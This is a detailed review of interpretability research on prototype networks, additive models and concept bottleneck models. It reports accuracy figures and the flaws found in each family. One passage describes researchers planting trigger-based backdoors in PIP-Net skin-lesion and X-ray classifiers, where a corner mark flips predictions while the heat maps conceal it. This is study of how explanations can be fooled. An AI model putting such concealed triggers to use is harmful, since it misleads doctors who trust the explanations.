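Even when a prototype and a patch look alike, the box on the photograph may be in the wrong place. ProtoPNet draws the box as if each of the 49 patch vectors described only its own square of the picture, but in a deep convolutional network, the receptive field of a patch vector can cover the whole photograph. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) points out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

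They tested the boxes by masking the highlighted pixels, which should sharply reduce the similarity if those pixels are the evidence for it. They masked up to 2% of each image in steps, starting with the most important pixels, and averaged the share of the similarity that remained over all the steps. They compared the original method of stretching the similarity map with two methods that trace the similarity back through the backbone. SmoothGrad averages how sensitive the similarity is to each pixel over several noisy copies of the image. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) divides the similarity among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

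The results differ between models. In ProtoTree, a related network that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, masking the pixels chosen by the original method left on average 95% of the similarity for patches of new bird photographs, compared with 65% for PRP. In a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, the figures were 71% and 60%. Xu-Darme and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the cropped photographs, in which the bird fills most of the picture and even a badly placed box is likely to overlap it.

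They also measured how often the highlighted pixels miss the bird, counting a miss when less than 5% of them fall on it. For ProtoTree, the original method put 51.9% of the patches in new photographs on the background, while PRP put only 0.5% there. Users of the original pictures would have thought that the model recognised birds by branches and sky, which was mostly untrue. For ProtoPNet, PRP made less difference, reducing the share from 8.8% to 8.0% with ResNet-50 and from 23.3% to 16.6% with VGG-19. The better pictures therefore suggest that ProtoTree matches almost no background, but ProtoPNet does seem to match some.

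PRP and SmoothGrad are post-hoc methods, which the prototype network was supposed to make unnecessary, and the choice between them changes what the user believes about the model. More precise pictures also don't always help people. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) applied PRP to a prototype whose box showed the back of a red-breasted merganser's head, and PRP highlighted the beak. In most of their examples, PRP highlighted the nearest edges, so it was unclear what the prototype stood for. Xu-Darme and colleagues add that a similarity can come from the right part of the bird and still depend on an abstract pattern that no one can recognise. They conclude that distance in latent space is not enough to make a model explainable by design.

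Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether pixels outside a prototype's box affect its similarity to the image. For each test photograph, they drew the box for the best-matching prototype and changed only the pixels outside it, looking for the changes that would lower the similarity most. If the box contained all the evidence for the match, the similarity would not fall.

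In ProtoPNet, the highest similarity fell by 23.7% on average, and the box moved to a partly different place. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. The prototype networks ProtoTree, TesNet and ProtoPool had the same problem to different degrees. TesNet compares vectors by projecting one onto the other instead of measuring distances, and ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes and favours those that match a single spot.

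Sacha and colleagues also tried to repair the models by changing how they were trained. The network processed each training photograph twice, once whole and once with everything outside the box blanked out, and an extra loss term penalised differences between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in half of the training photographs with grey or noise. The table compares each original model with the modified version they selected for it. "Box shift" is the share of the combined area of the old and new boxes that lies in only one of them.

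| Model | Fall in similarity | Box shift | Accuracy before and after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| TesNet, repaired | 0.1% | 9.0% | 82.6% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 8.4% | 30.0% | 81.2% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% → 70.4% |
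| ProtoTree, repaired | 1.7% | 20.7% | 82.9% → 78.0% |

The changes were designed to do as much damage as possible, so these cases show how much the surroundings can affect a similarity, which may be more than they do in a typical photograph. Still, the repair is among the most successful in this literature, although it hardly improved ProtoPool. It does not reduce accuracy on normal photographs, but the second pass makes training about 40% longer. Unlike PRP, which corrects the picture, it changes the model to fit the picture.

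The drop in similarity also depends on the backbone. In an unrepaired ProtoPNet with VGG-16, which has a narrower receptive field than the ResNet, the similarity fell by only 7.0%. Designing the network to have a small receptive field would reduce the drop further, and other models do this.

Experts can also teach a model where the evidence should be. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues did so in 2021 with IAIA-BL, a prototype network for breast lesions in mammograms. Radiologists marked the relevant pixels on some of the training images, and training penalised prototypes for matching anything outside the marks. The prototypes represent types of lesion edge, such as one with radiating spikes, and the model uses them to estimate the risk of cancer. It classified the edges as accurately as a black-box model trained on the same images. This approach directly addresses the worry about artefacts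 and healthy tissue, and it gives the prototypes medical names.

But the penalty applies to the similarity map, which the backbone has already computed. As Sacha and colleagues explain, a high similarity inside the marked area can still depend on pixels outside it. The marks also show where a radiologist looks but not which property of the edge they judge, so a prototype could sit on the edge of a tumour and respond to its brightness instead of its spikes. Finally, the method needs experts who already know which region matters, and they don't know this when researchers hope to learn something new from the model.

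### A bird classifier with car prototypes

Most of these tests alter the photographs, but Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, altered the prototypes instead. They used ProtoViT, a later network that uses a vision transformer backbone and compares small groups of image patches with prototypes. After training it on the 200 bird species, they replaced each of the 2,000 prototypes with the most similar piece of a car photograph and briefly retrained the model.

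The resulting model identifies birds by comparing them with cars. Accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7% with the best of three backbones, but from 86.1% to 83.6% and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the other two. In one explanation, the model recognises the least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembles a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes match black wings to black car doors, or blue birds to blue paintwork.

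Anyone who saw a whole car among the explanations would notice it, so the experiment matters for what it implies about normal prototypes. If headlights can replace birds' eyes as prototypes with a loss of one or two points of accuracy, then the original model's accuracy is no evidence that its prototypes mean what they seem to mean. A likely explanation is that the similarities to 2,000 fixed points describe a vector's position in latent space quite precisely, whatever the points are, and that the retrained weights can recover the species from this position. The backbone has already separated the species, so the prototypes serve as reference points and it hardly matters what their pictures show.

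Baniecki and Biecek also warn of confirmation bias. People who see two small patches side by side look for something the patches share, and usually find it. Nobody has established that the model compares colours or round shapes, but it is tempting to say so even with the car prototypes. Real bird prototypes make this mistake more tempting and harder to catch.

The same study also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, a prototype network in which each entry of a patch vector acts as a prototype. An attacker with access to the training process can build in a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger such as a small mark in the corner of an image. The tasks were to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. On average, the trigger changed the prediction in about 85% of images, and accuracy on clean images dropped by at most about five points. The explanations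 did not reveal the trigger in either version of the attack. In one version, the explanation stayed close to the one for the clean image even though the prediction flipped. In the other, the explanation also changed and pointed to plausible but irrelevant places.

PIP-Net's predictions still come from its prototype scores, so the trigger must change some of those scores, but the changes do not show in the heat maps a doctor would look at. Baniecki and Biecek offer no tested defence. They note that PIP-Net has no projection stage, which makes it safe from prototype replacement. They also expect concept bottleneck models to be harder to manipulate, because people can compare a named concept with the image, but they did not test this.

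### How many prototypes settle a decision

ProtoPNet computes 2,000 similarities for a bird image, but a user sees perhaps ten, so the usual explanation would be incomplete even if every prototype meant exactly what its picture suggests. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) asked in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* whether the displayed similarities are enough to determine the prediction.

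In an invented example, a model has five prototypes for two species of penguin. One photograph has similarities of 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2 to these prototypes. The weighted sums are 47 for "emperor penguin" and 115 for "royal penguin", so the model predicts "royal penguin". The highest similarity, 8, is to the prototype of a royal penguin's beak, so the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. Another photograph has similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The beak is still the best match, so the explanation is the same, but the sums are now 137 and 115, and the model predicts "emperor penguin".

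Soria and colleagues define an explanation as a list of similarities such that any input that agrees with the list must receive the same label. To find one, they start with only the highest similarity on the list. Each unlisted similarity can be anything from zero to the lowest value on the list, so the procedure sets it to whichever extreme favours a rival class. If the rival could then outscore the predicted class, the procedure adds the next prototype's similarity to the list and repeats the check.

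In the mallard example, listing only the mallard's head (4.61) does not guarantee the prediction, because both gull prototypes could also reach 4.61 and give the gull a score of 9.22. Adding the mallard's wing (3.26) limits the gull to 6.52, less than the mallard's 7.87, so two of the four prototypes are enough.

Real models need far more prototypes to settle a prediction. For a ProtoPNet with 84% accuracy on the bird photographs, the average list had 239 prototypes. The average was 25 for car models, 78 for cat and dog breeds, and 288 for flowers, and it was below ten only for handwritten digits. Incorrect predictions needed longer lists than correct ones (352 prototypes against 217 for birds), so an unusually long list could serve as a warning. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations are misleading in the sense that they do not settle the prediction.

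This standard is strict because the procedure allows any combination of similarities within the bounds, including many that no photograph could produce. Ten prototypes may therefore predict the label well in practice without proving it. The lists are also longer because some prototypes repeat each other. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed its neck, so a list of several hundred prototypes may contain far fewer distinct facts. Still, the length of the lists undermines the idea that a user who has seen the top matches has seen the reason for the decision.

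The group also tried to shorten the lists with geometry. If a patch is very close to one prototype, it must be far from any prototype that is far from the first, so one known distance limits many others. This shortened the lists for small images. For bird images, where each list entry pairs a patch with a prototype, correct predictions needed 671 pairs on average, while incorrect ones needed all 98,000.

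A different prediction head shortens the list of prototypes more. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other prototype networks and compared them on the same bird photographs. A newly trained ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average, ProtoPool 67, TesNet 58 and PIP-Net 18, with accuracies between 82.5% and 86.8%. The counts vary widely between photographs. Soria and colleagues credit PIP-Net's short lists to its sparse prediction head, which has few weights and no negative ones. A patient user could look through eighteen prototypes, though that is still a lot.

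However, the guarantee covers only the step from similarity scores to label. The scores themselves come from the backbone and are taken as given. The same procedure would work on the bird classifier with car prototypes, where it could produce a short, valid proof that a bird is labeled a least auklet because parts of it match a headlight and a door.

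## BagNet and neural additive models

An additive head computes its output as a sum of terms, so a reader can see exactly how much each term contributed. ProtoPNet's class scores are also sums, but each similarity in them may depend on the whole photograph. How useful it is to see a term's contribution therefore depends on what goes into the term. Depending on the additive model, a term receives one column of a table, one small patch of a photograph, or a few features that a deep network has computed from the entire input.

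### One network per variable

Statisticians have fitted additive models to tables of data since the 1980s. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each variable its own neural network and added up the outputs:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

The networks train together, but f₁ receives only x₁ and f₂ receives only x₂. After training, Agarwal and colleagues shift each function so its average over the training data is zero, and the constant β sets the baseline. For a yes-or-no prediction, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability.

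Suppose such a model predicts from a machine's temperature and age whether it will break down within a year. Its constant β is −2, and its two networks return these values:

| Temperature | f₁ | Age | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | −1.1 | 1 year | 0.3 |
| 80 °C | −0.4 | 5 years | −0.9 |
| 100 °C | 1.5 | 10 years | 0.6 |

A five-year-old machine at 100 °C has a score of −2 + 1.5 − 0.9 = −1.4, or a 20% chance of breaking down. A ten-year-old machine at the same temperature has a score of 0.1 and a 52% chance. The terms are exact shares of the score but not of the probability. Ageing from five to ten years adds 1.5 to the score at any temperature, but at 60 °C this raises the chance only from 2% to 8%.

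In one of Agarwal and colleagues' designs, each f has three hidden layers and about 6,400 weights. Nobody needs to read the weights, because f takes one number and returns one number, so a graph can show all of its behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues call these graphs "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction". The temperature term cannot contain information about age beyond what the temperature itself reveals, because its network receives only the temperature.

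"Neural Additive Models: Interpretable Machine Learning with Neural Nets" compares neural additive models with other methods on several datasets. The table shows a ranking score for predictions of deaths in intensive care (higher is better) and prediction errors for Californian house prices and credit scores (lower is better). Explainable boosting machines are additive models built from small decision trees.

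| Model | Intensive care | House prices | Credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.835 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| Unrestricted deep network | 0.832 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The restriction barely worsens predictions for intensive care, but it increases the error for house prices by 14%. In return, the user can check the curves against common knowledge. The house-price curve for longitude, for example, jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles.

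### One score per patch

Photographs have no such columns, but a designer can cut them into patches and add up a score for each patch. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, did this with a model called BagNet. They started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 by 3 convolutions with 1 by 1 convolutions, which don't mix neighbouring positions. This shrinks the receptive field of each final feature to q by q pixels, where q is 9, 17 or 33, while the whole photograph is 224 by 224 pixels.

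For each patch x_p, the backbone g computes 2,048 features, and a linear layer turns them into a score for every class. The score for class c is the average over all N patches:

score_c = (1/N) · Σ_p w_c · g(x_p)

A softmax then converts the class scores into probabilities. Because the layer and the average are both linear, a patch's contribution to the class score is exactly w_c · g(x_p)/N. The score does not depend on where the patches are relative to each other.

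Brendel and Bethge found that BagNet's five best guesses included the correct ImageNet class for 80.5% of images with 17-pixel patches and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular for images, scored about the same as the 17-pixel version. Ordinary networks were already more accurate in 2019 and have improved since, but few people had expected such accuracy from such small patches.

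BagNet's heat maps avoid the problem with ProtoPNet's boxes because pixels outside a patch cannot affect that patch's score. Brendel and Bethge contrast them with class activation maps, an older kind of heat map computed from features that may depend on the whole image.

The exact locations showed that BagNet relied on some odd evidence. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the photograph. It identified book jackets mainly by their lettering, so it confused them with printed T-shirts. It mistook a photograph of a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because cut cucumber in the picture had apple-like green edges.

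A user knows where the evidence for "tench" is, but not whether the score came from the shape of the fingers, the colour of the skin, the green behind them or some other property of the patch. A complete table of the patch network's behaviour would answer this, but it would need about 10²⁰⁸⁸ entries, because a colour patch of 17 by 17 pixels consists of 867 numbers with 256 possible values each. Even for 9 by 9 patches of pure black and white pixels, the table would need 2⁸¹ entries, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴.

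Brendel and Bethge instead looked at the highest-scoring patches for each class, as Rao and colleagues did with whole photographs for their SAE directions. A small patch is easier to judge because it contains less that could have caused the score. But the highest-scoring patches are only a sample, and people may misread them. JPEG compresses images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so a BagNet could probably learn the compression artefacts that misled ProtoPNet, and its heat map would show only where the artefacts were.

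Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" only for how BagNet combines evidence from patches. They also criticised ProtoPNet for relying on distances in latent space, and the same caution applies to BagNet's own 2,048 features.

### Exact formulas with unnamed variables

Agarwal and colleagues suggested that additive models could also work on features learned from images or speech, but agreed with Lipton that the features themselves must be interpretable.

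In *From Embeddings to Equations*, Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025) built classifiers of this kind on three frozen backbones: ModernBERT for text, DINOv2 for images, and SigLIP for images with captions. Each backbone turns its input into a vector of 768 to 1,152 numbers. The researchers divided these numbers into three to five groups and used genetic programming, a search that mutates and recombines formulas, to find a short formula for each group and class. The formulas use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The score for a class is the sum of its formulas, so the model is additive over groups of features, not single features.

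They ran the search 30 times per dataset and picked a simple model from among the best. The table shows each chosen model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) and the number of symbols in a typical class's formula.

| Task | F1 | Features used | Symbols per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.991 | 17 of 1,024 | 15 |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 0.991 | 76 of 1,024 | 164 |
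| Positive or negative sentences | 0.979 | 31 of 768 | 70 |
| Topics of newsgroup posts | 0.810 | 113 of 768 | 109 |
| Matching captions to images | 0.991 | 34 of 1,152 | 270 |

The typical formula for a digit uses only four features, and a person could evaluate it with a pocket calculator. But the features have names like d112 and d687, the two that contribute most to the newsgroup model. Khorshidi and colleagues plot how the predicted probabilities change on average as one feature, such as d112, varies, but nobody knows what d112 measures. If the model had a separate curve for every feature, as a neural additive model does, the plots would be exact, but we still wouldn't know what the features measure.

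As in the identity-head argument, the backbone has already done nearly all the computation needed to tell digits apart, so a 15-symbol formula can classify them without containing anything about loops or strokes.

Some researchers try to give the axes a meaning. *Neural Additive Image Model* (2024) studies how the photographs of Airbnb hosts affect rental prices. It combines an additive model with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that can turn feature vectors back into pictures. A person still has to say what differs between the pictures. In *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026) fit equations to images and measurements of materials. They hold that the variables in such an equation should be traceable to the raw data and comparable with established physical quantities. The features in the digit formulas meet neither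 condition.

### Why the size of the input matters

These models suggest that hidden computation does less harm when its input is smaller, because people can then see everything it does. If a hidden function takes k inputs with 100 distinguishable values each, a table of its behaviour has 100ᵏ rows. That is 100 rows for one variable, 10,000 for two, a million for three, and far too many to inspect for a patch of pixels.

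The count has to start from inputs that people already understand. The digit formulas take only four numbers, but the hidden part of that model, DINOv2, takes the entire image as input.

The size of the hidden network matters much less. *Emb-GAM*, a text classifier, passes each piece of a text separately through a pre-trained language model and fits a linear model to the results. The language model may have hundreds of millions of weights, but if the pieces are single words, each word always makes the same contribution. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the designer can list all 20,000 contributions and discard the language model. With pairs of words, the list could grow to 400 million entries.

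### Variables that act together

A sum of one-variable terms cannot represent a case where heat harms only old machines. The usual remedy is to add terms for pairs of variables, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a heat map can display. However, *dnamite* (2025), which describes a software package for neural additive models, notes that a variable's own curve no longer shows its whole contribution once the variable appears in a pair.

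In a worked example from *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), the single terms for two variables contribute −0.36 and 0.13, and their pair term contributes 0.25. Someone who looked only at the two single-term curves would conclude that these variables lower the score by 0.23, but with the pair term included, they raise it by 0.02.

Thirty variables have 435 possible pairs, so designers usually keep only the most useful ones. But Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the heat maps of pair terms in popular additive models have such irregular contours that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike instead restricts every pair term to a single smooth hill. Even a function of two inputs therefore has to be simple, as well as fully displayed, for people to understand it.

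Some models keep the appearance of a sum but lose the small inputs. In *Neural Additive Experts* (2026), each variable still has its own term, but the term is a weighted mixture of several functions:

term_i = r_i1(x) · g_i1(x_i) + … + r_iK(x) · g_iK(x_i)

The functions g depend only on x_i, but the weights r depend on the whole input x. This is the same kind of bypass as the input-dependent weights in De Felice and colleagues' causal model. No curve over x_i can show the term completely, although a penalty during training can push the model back towards an ordinary sum.

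Stacking additive models has a similar effect. *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* (2025), a paper on the soil carbon cycle, describes feeding the outputs of one layer of neural additive models into another. Each function in the stack has one input and can be plotted, but the stack as a whole can approximate any continuous function. For example, it can multiply two inputs using only sums and squares, since x₁ · x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²]. The principle therefore applies only if the small functions feed directly into the final sum. In a deep stack, a reader would have to work out how hundreds of readable curves combine, which is the original problem of reading a neural network.

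### Inputs that vary together

Correlated variables cause another problem. If machines always run hotter as they age, the data are not enough to determine how much of the risk to attribute to temperature and how much to age. Part of the effect can move from one curve to the other with almost no change in the model's predictions.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, demonstrate this with artificial data. The outcome depends on the variables X₁, X₅ and X₆, but X₅ is almost exactly the square of another variable, X₃. A neural additive model with the three correct variables had an average error of 0.528. A second model, with X₃ in place of X₅, had an average error of 0.539, about the same given the variation between runs. Its curve for X₃ is clear, although X₃ has no direct effect on the outcome.

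This leaves the model transparent, because each set of curves describes its own model exactly, but it makes the curves an unreliable guide to the world and complicates repairs. Agarwal and colleagues trained an additive model to predict reoffending from the records of defendants in Florida, and the curve for race gave Black defendants a higher risk than white or Asian defendants. They propose setting this curve to zero after training. They advise against removing race beforehand, because its influence would then probably spread to correlated variables. But the example from Zhang and colleagues implies that some of that influence may end up in other curves anyway, and setting the curve for race to zero would leave that part in place.

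The tench has the same cause. Fingers and fish appear together in the training photographs, so a BagNet can give the credit to either.

### The accuracy lost to small patches

Because BagNet adds up local evidence, five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than an actual bicycle with two wheels and a frame. Larger patches can contain more of an object's shape. Widening them from 17 to 33 pixels raised accuracy from 80.5% to 87.6%, but also nearly quadrupled the number of pixels each hidden computation can use.

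Ordinary networks may rely on local evidence more than their size suggests. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that kept the textures but destroyed the overall shapes. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. Brendel and Bethge also covered the hundred 8 by 8 squares that a heat map ranked highest and measured ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class. Using heat maps from the 17-pixel BagNet lowered this probability to 0.263, compared with 0.379 for the best of four post-hoc methods, even though those methods had access to ResNet-50 itself. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts of the image more than VGG-16 did, so a purely local model misses information that those networks use.

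Even the smallest patches that Brendel and Bethge tried on photographs, 9 pixels wide, are far too large for BagNet's function to be tabulated. BagNet is still useful for measurement, because its accuracy on a task is a lower bound on the best accuracy any model could achieve from patches of the same size. Researchers have since used it to audit concept bottleneck models.

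## Concept bottleneck models on the CUB bird dataset

BagNet limits what a score can depend on, but people still have to work out what the score means. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), people choose the meanings first, by labelling named properties, called concepts, in the training images. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues take an ordinary image network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and train each unit to predict its concept. The layers after this one form the head, which receives only the concept predictions. After training, the network predicts the concepts for each new image, so nobody has to label them.

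Similar models for faces and animals date from 2009, but ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the idea by showing that the gap in accuracy had become small.

### Two losses and three ways to train

Each training example consists of an image x, its concept labels c₁, …, c_k and its label y. A concept loss, L_C, compares each of the backbone's scores, g_j(x), with its concept label. A task loss, L_Y, compares the head's prediction with y. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to combine them:

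1. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and fits h to predict y from the true concept labels. When the model is in use, h receives g's predictions instead.
2. Sequential training fits g in the same way, and then fits h to g's predictions.
3. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y(h(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j).

The constant λ sets how much weight the concepts get in training. At λ = 0, training doesn't use the concept labels, and the model is a black box with one narrow layer. A very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training.

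Koh and colleagues tested the design on bird species and on 36,369 knee x-rays. The knee models grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The last column of the table shows the typical error in this grade, so lower is better.

| Training | Species accuracy | Bird concept accuracy | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 0.435 |
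| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% | 0.418 |
| Black box | 82.5% | – | 0.441 |

On the knee task, a sequential CBM needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the black-box model. On the bird task, joint training with λ set to only 0.01 recovered most of the lost accuracy, because the task loss can reshape the concept scores.

### Correcting a concept

CBMs became popular largely because users can intervene by correcting concept scores. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the x-ray, she can change that score and the head will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the recorded concept labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

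Koh and colleagues corrected whole groups of bird attributes at once, such as all wing colours, because a person can judge them all by looking at the wing once. The heads of the sequential and joint models receive scores without an upper limit, so no particular value means "yes". The researchers therefore used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Accuracy rose substantially after several corrections. These results are optimistic, because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and all birds of a species have the same attributes.

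Independent models gained the most, since their heads learned from the same true labels that the expert supplies. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) confirms this ranking. On SkinCon, a dataset of skin conditions, corrections increased the error of sequential and joint models. Koh and colleagues saw the same effect in a joint knee model with a low λ. This suggests that the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, since replacing them with true values should not otherwise make the predictions worse.

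One experiment suggests that concepts can also protect a model from misleading evidence. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and for the test they shuffled the pairings. The black box correctly identified 37.3% of the test birds and the joint CBM 51.8%. Several species share each concept, so it appears against various backgrounds, and the background is less useful for predicting the concept than for predicting the species. This protection covers only shortcuts that differ between species sharing a concept.

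### How the birds got their labels

The bird photographs come from CUB, the dataset of 200 species on which Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet. CUB also lists 312 attributes, such as beak shape and wing colour. For each photograph, a single crowdworker, not a bird expert, judged which attributes it shows and rated their own certainty. The results are noisy because workers might describe the same species differently, with one choosing "red" for the belly and another "reddish-brown".

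Koh and colleagues reduced the noise with a majority vote for each species. If workers saw black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, they labeled every crow as having black wings. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species after the vote, which left 112.

The vote removes errors, but it also removes differences between photographs of the same species. Males and females get the same labels even if their plumage differs, and a bird whose tail is behind a branch still has tail labels. Because all photographs of a species share one list of 112 labels, a model that recognises the species by any means could predict the whole list correctly without detecting any of the attributes in the photograph. The 97% accuracy in the table is therefore weak evidence that the model detected the attributes. Absent attributes also outnumber present ones by about nine to one on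 average, so many of the labels are easy to predict.

These details matter because much research relies on CUB. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, surveyed 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB, while the next most common dataset appeared in 22. They list noisy, missing and subjective labels among CUB's faults, and say that correcting its concepts has no clear practical purpose.

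### Three species in one beak score

An invented example shows how a score with a correct name can carry more than its name. Suppose a model knows three birds with curved beaks, and its "curved beak" score is 0.91 for curlews, 0.93 for ibises and 0.95 for sunbirds. All three scores mean "yes", and anyone checking concept accuracy would mark them correct. Let s be this score, and let the head use these formulas:

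curlew = 0,  ibis = s − 0.92,  sunbird = 2s − 1.86

The highest result wins:

| Beak score s | Curlew | Ibis | Sunbird | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.04 | curlew |
| 0.93 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | ibis |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 | sunbird |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.14 | sunbird |

The head tells all three species apart using the score for a property they share, so the score leaks even though there is no bypass. In the last row, a user intervenes by confirming that a curlew's beak is curved and setting the score to 1, which makes the head classify the curlew as a sunbird.

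### The first measurements of leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage by training knee models with only one concept each and comparing them with predictions from the true value of that concept. The true values gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A number meant to describe a single bone spur must therefore have carried much of the information about the grade. Independent and sequential models showed much less leakage.

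Margeloiu and colleagues also drew heat maps for the bird models. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, even with independent training. The researchers add that existing heat-map methods may be unsuitable for CBMs.

Separate training does not prevent leakage, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. The correct label was always "no", so the labels contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even, and the network received none from any other source. A second network could still tell odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy using only the two scores, when guessing gives 50%. This was possible because a soft score depends on how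 far an image is from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and some digits are closer to it than others. The score therefore contains information about the image even when the concept is absent.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues used a label that depended on whether at least two of three numbers were positive, and gave a joint model concepts for only two of the numbers. They measured AUC, the probability that a positive example ranks above a negative one. Predicting from the true values of the two concepts gave an AUC of 0.875, but the model reached 0.999 because its two scores also carried information about the third number. Adding an unnamed unit for the missing concept did not reliably keep leaked information out of the named scores, and neither did training the scores to be uncorrelated.

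### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models (CEMs), which date from 2022, deliberately give each concept more room. For each concept i, the network computes a probability p_i and two vectors from the image, e_i⁺ for "present" and e_i⁻ for "absent". The head receives their mixture:

p_i · e_i⁺ + (1 − p_i) · e_i⁻

The user sees only the score p_i for each concept. With 112 concepts and vectors of 16 numbers, that is 112 numbers, while the head receives 1,792. Both vectors are computed from the image, so the vector for a curved beak can be different for every species even when p_i is 1. The head can therefore use information about the species that the user cannot see in the scores.

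A user intervenes by setting p_i to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors, including any other information it contains. Training includes the same kind of intervention, with the true label replacing each p_i a quarter of the time, so CEMs respond well to corrections despite the bypass.

### What the true concepts can support

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) examined how much of the accuracy on CUB the concepts could explain. It first compared the species labels with what crowdworkers had recorded for each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked an attribute as present where the species label marks it as absent.

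A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore be about 82% accurate when scored against the species labels, but CBMs and CEMs reach about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that these models must be predicting what is typical of a species, including attributes that are not visible. Some of the disagreements between the workers and the species labels are workers' mistakes, which a good model should not copy. However, agreement rises only to 84% among the labels the workers were most certain of, so doubtful judgements are not the main cause of the disagreements.

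They then trained three kinds of classifier to name the species in each photograph from the workers' labels alone. The best reached 37.5% accuracy. Random guessing would give 0.5%, so the concepts are informative, but common CBMs and CEMs exceed 70%.

A model can legitimately exceed this accuracy, because the labels contain errors and a yes-or-no label cannot record details that an image model could use, such as a beak being only slightly curved. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as the middle of a rough band. A model that scores far above it is not necessarily faulty, but someone has to find out where the extra accuracy comes from.

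### Probes for a bypass

To look for a bypass, Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to its concept scores. If the probe identifies species less well than the model, the model may be using something other than the scores. The researchers also fitted probes to scores rounded to yes or no and to the CEM's hidden vectors. They trained each model once with the species labels and once with the labels for individual photographs.

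| Model and labels | Model itself | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
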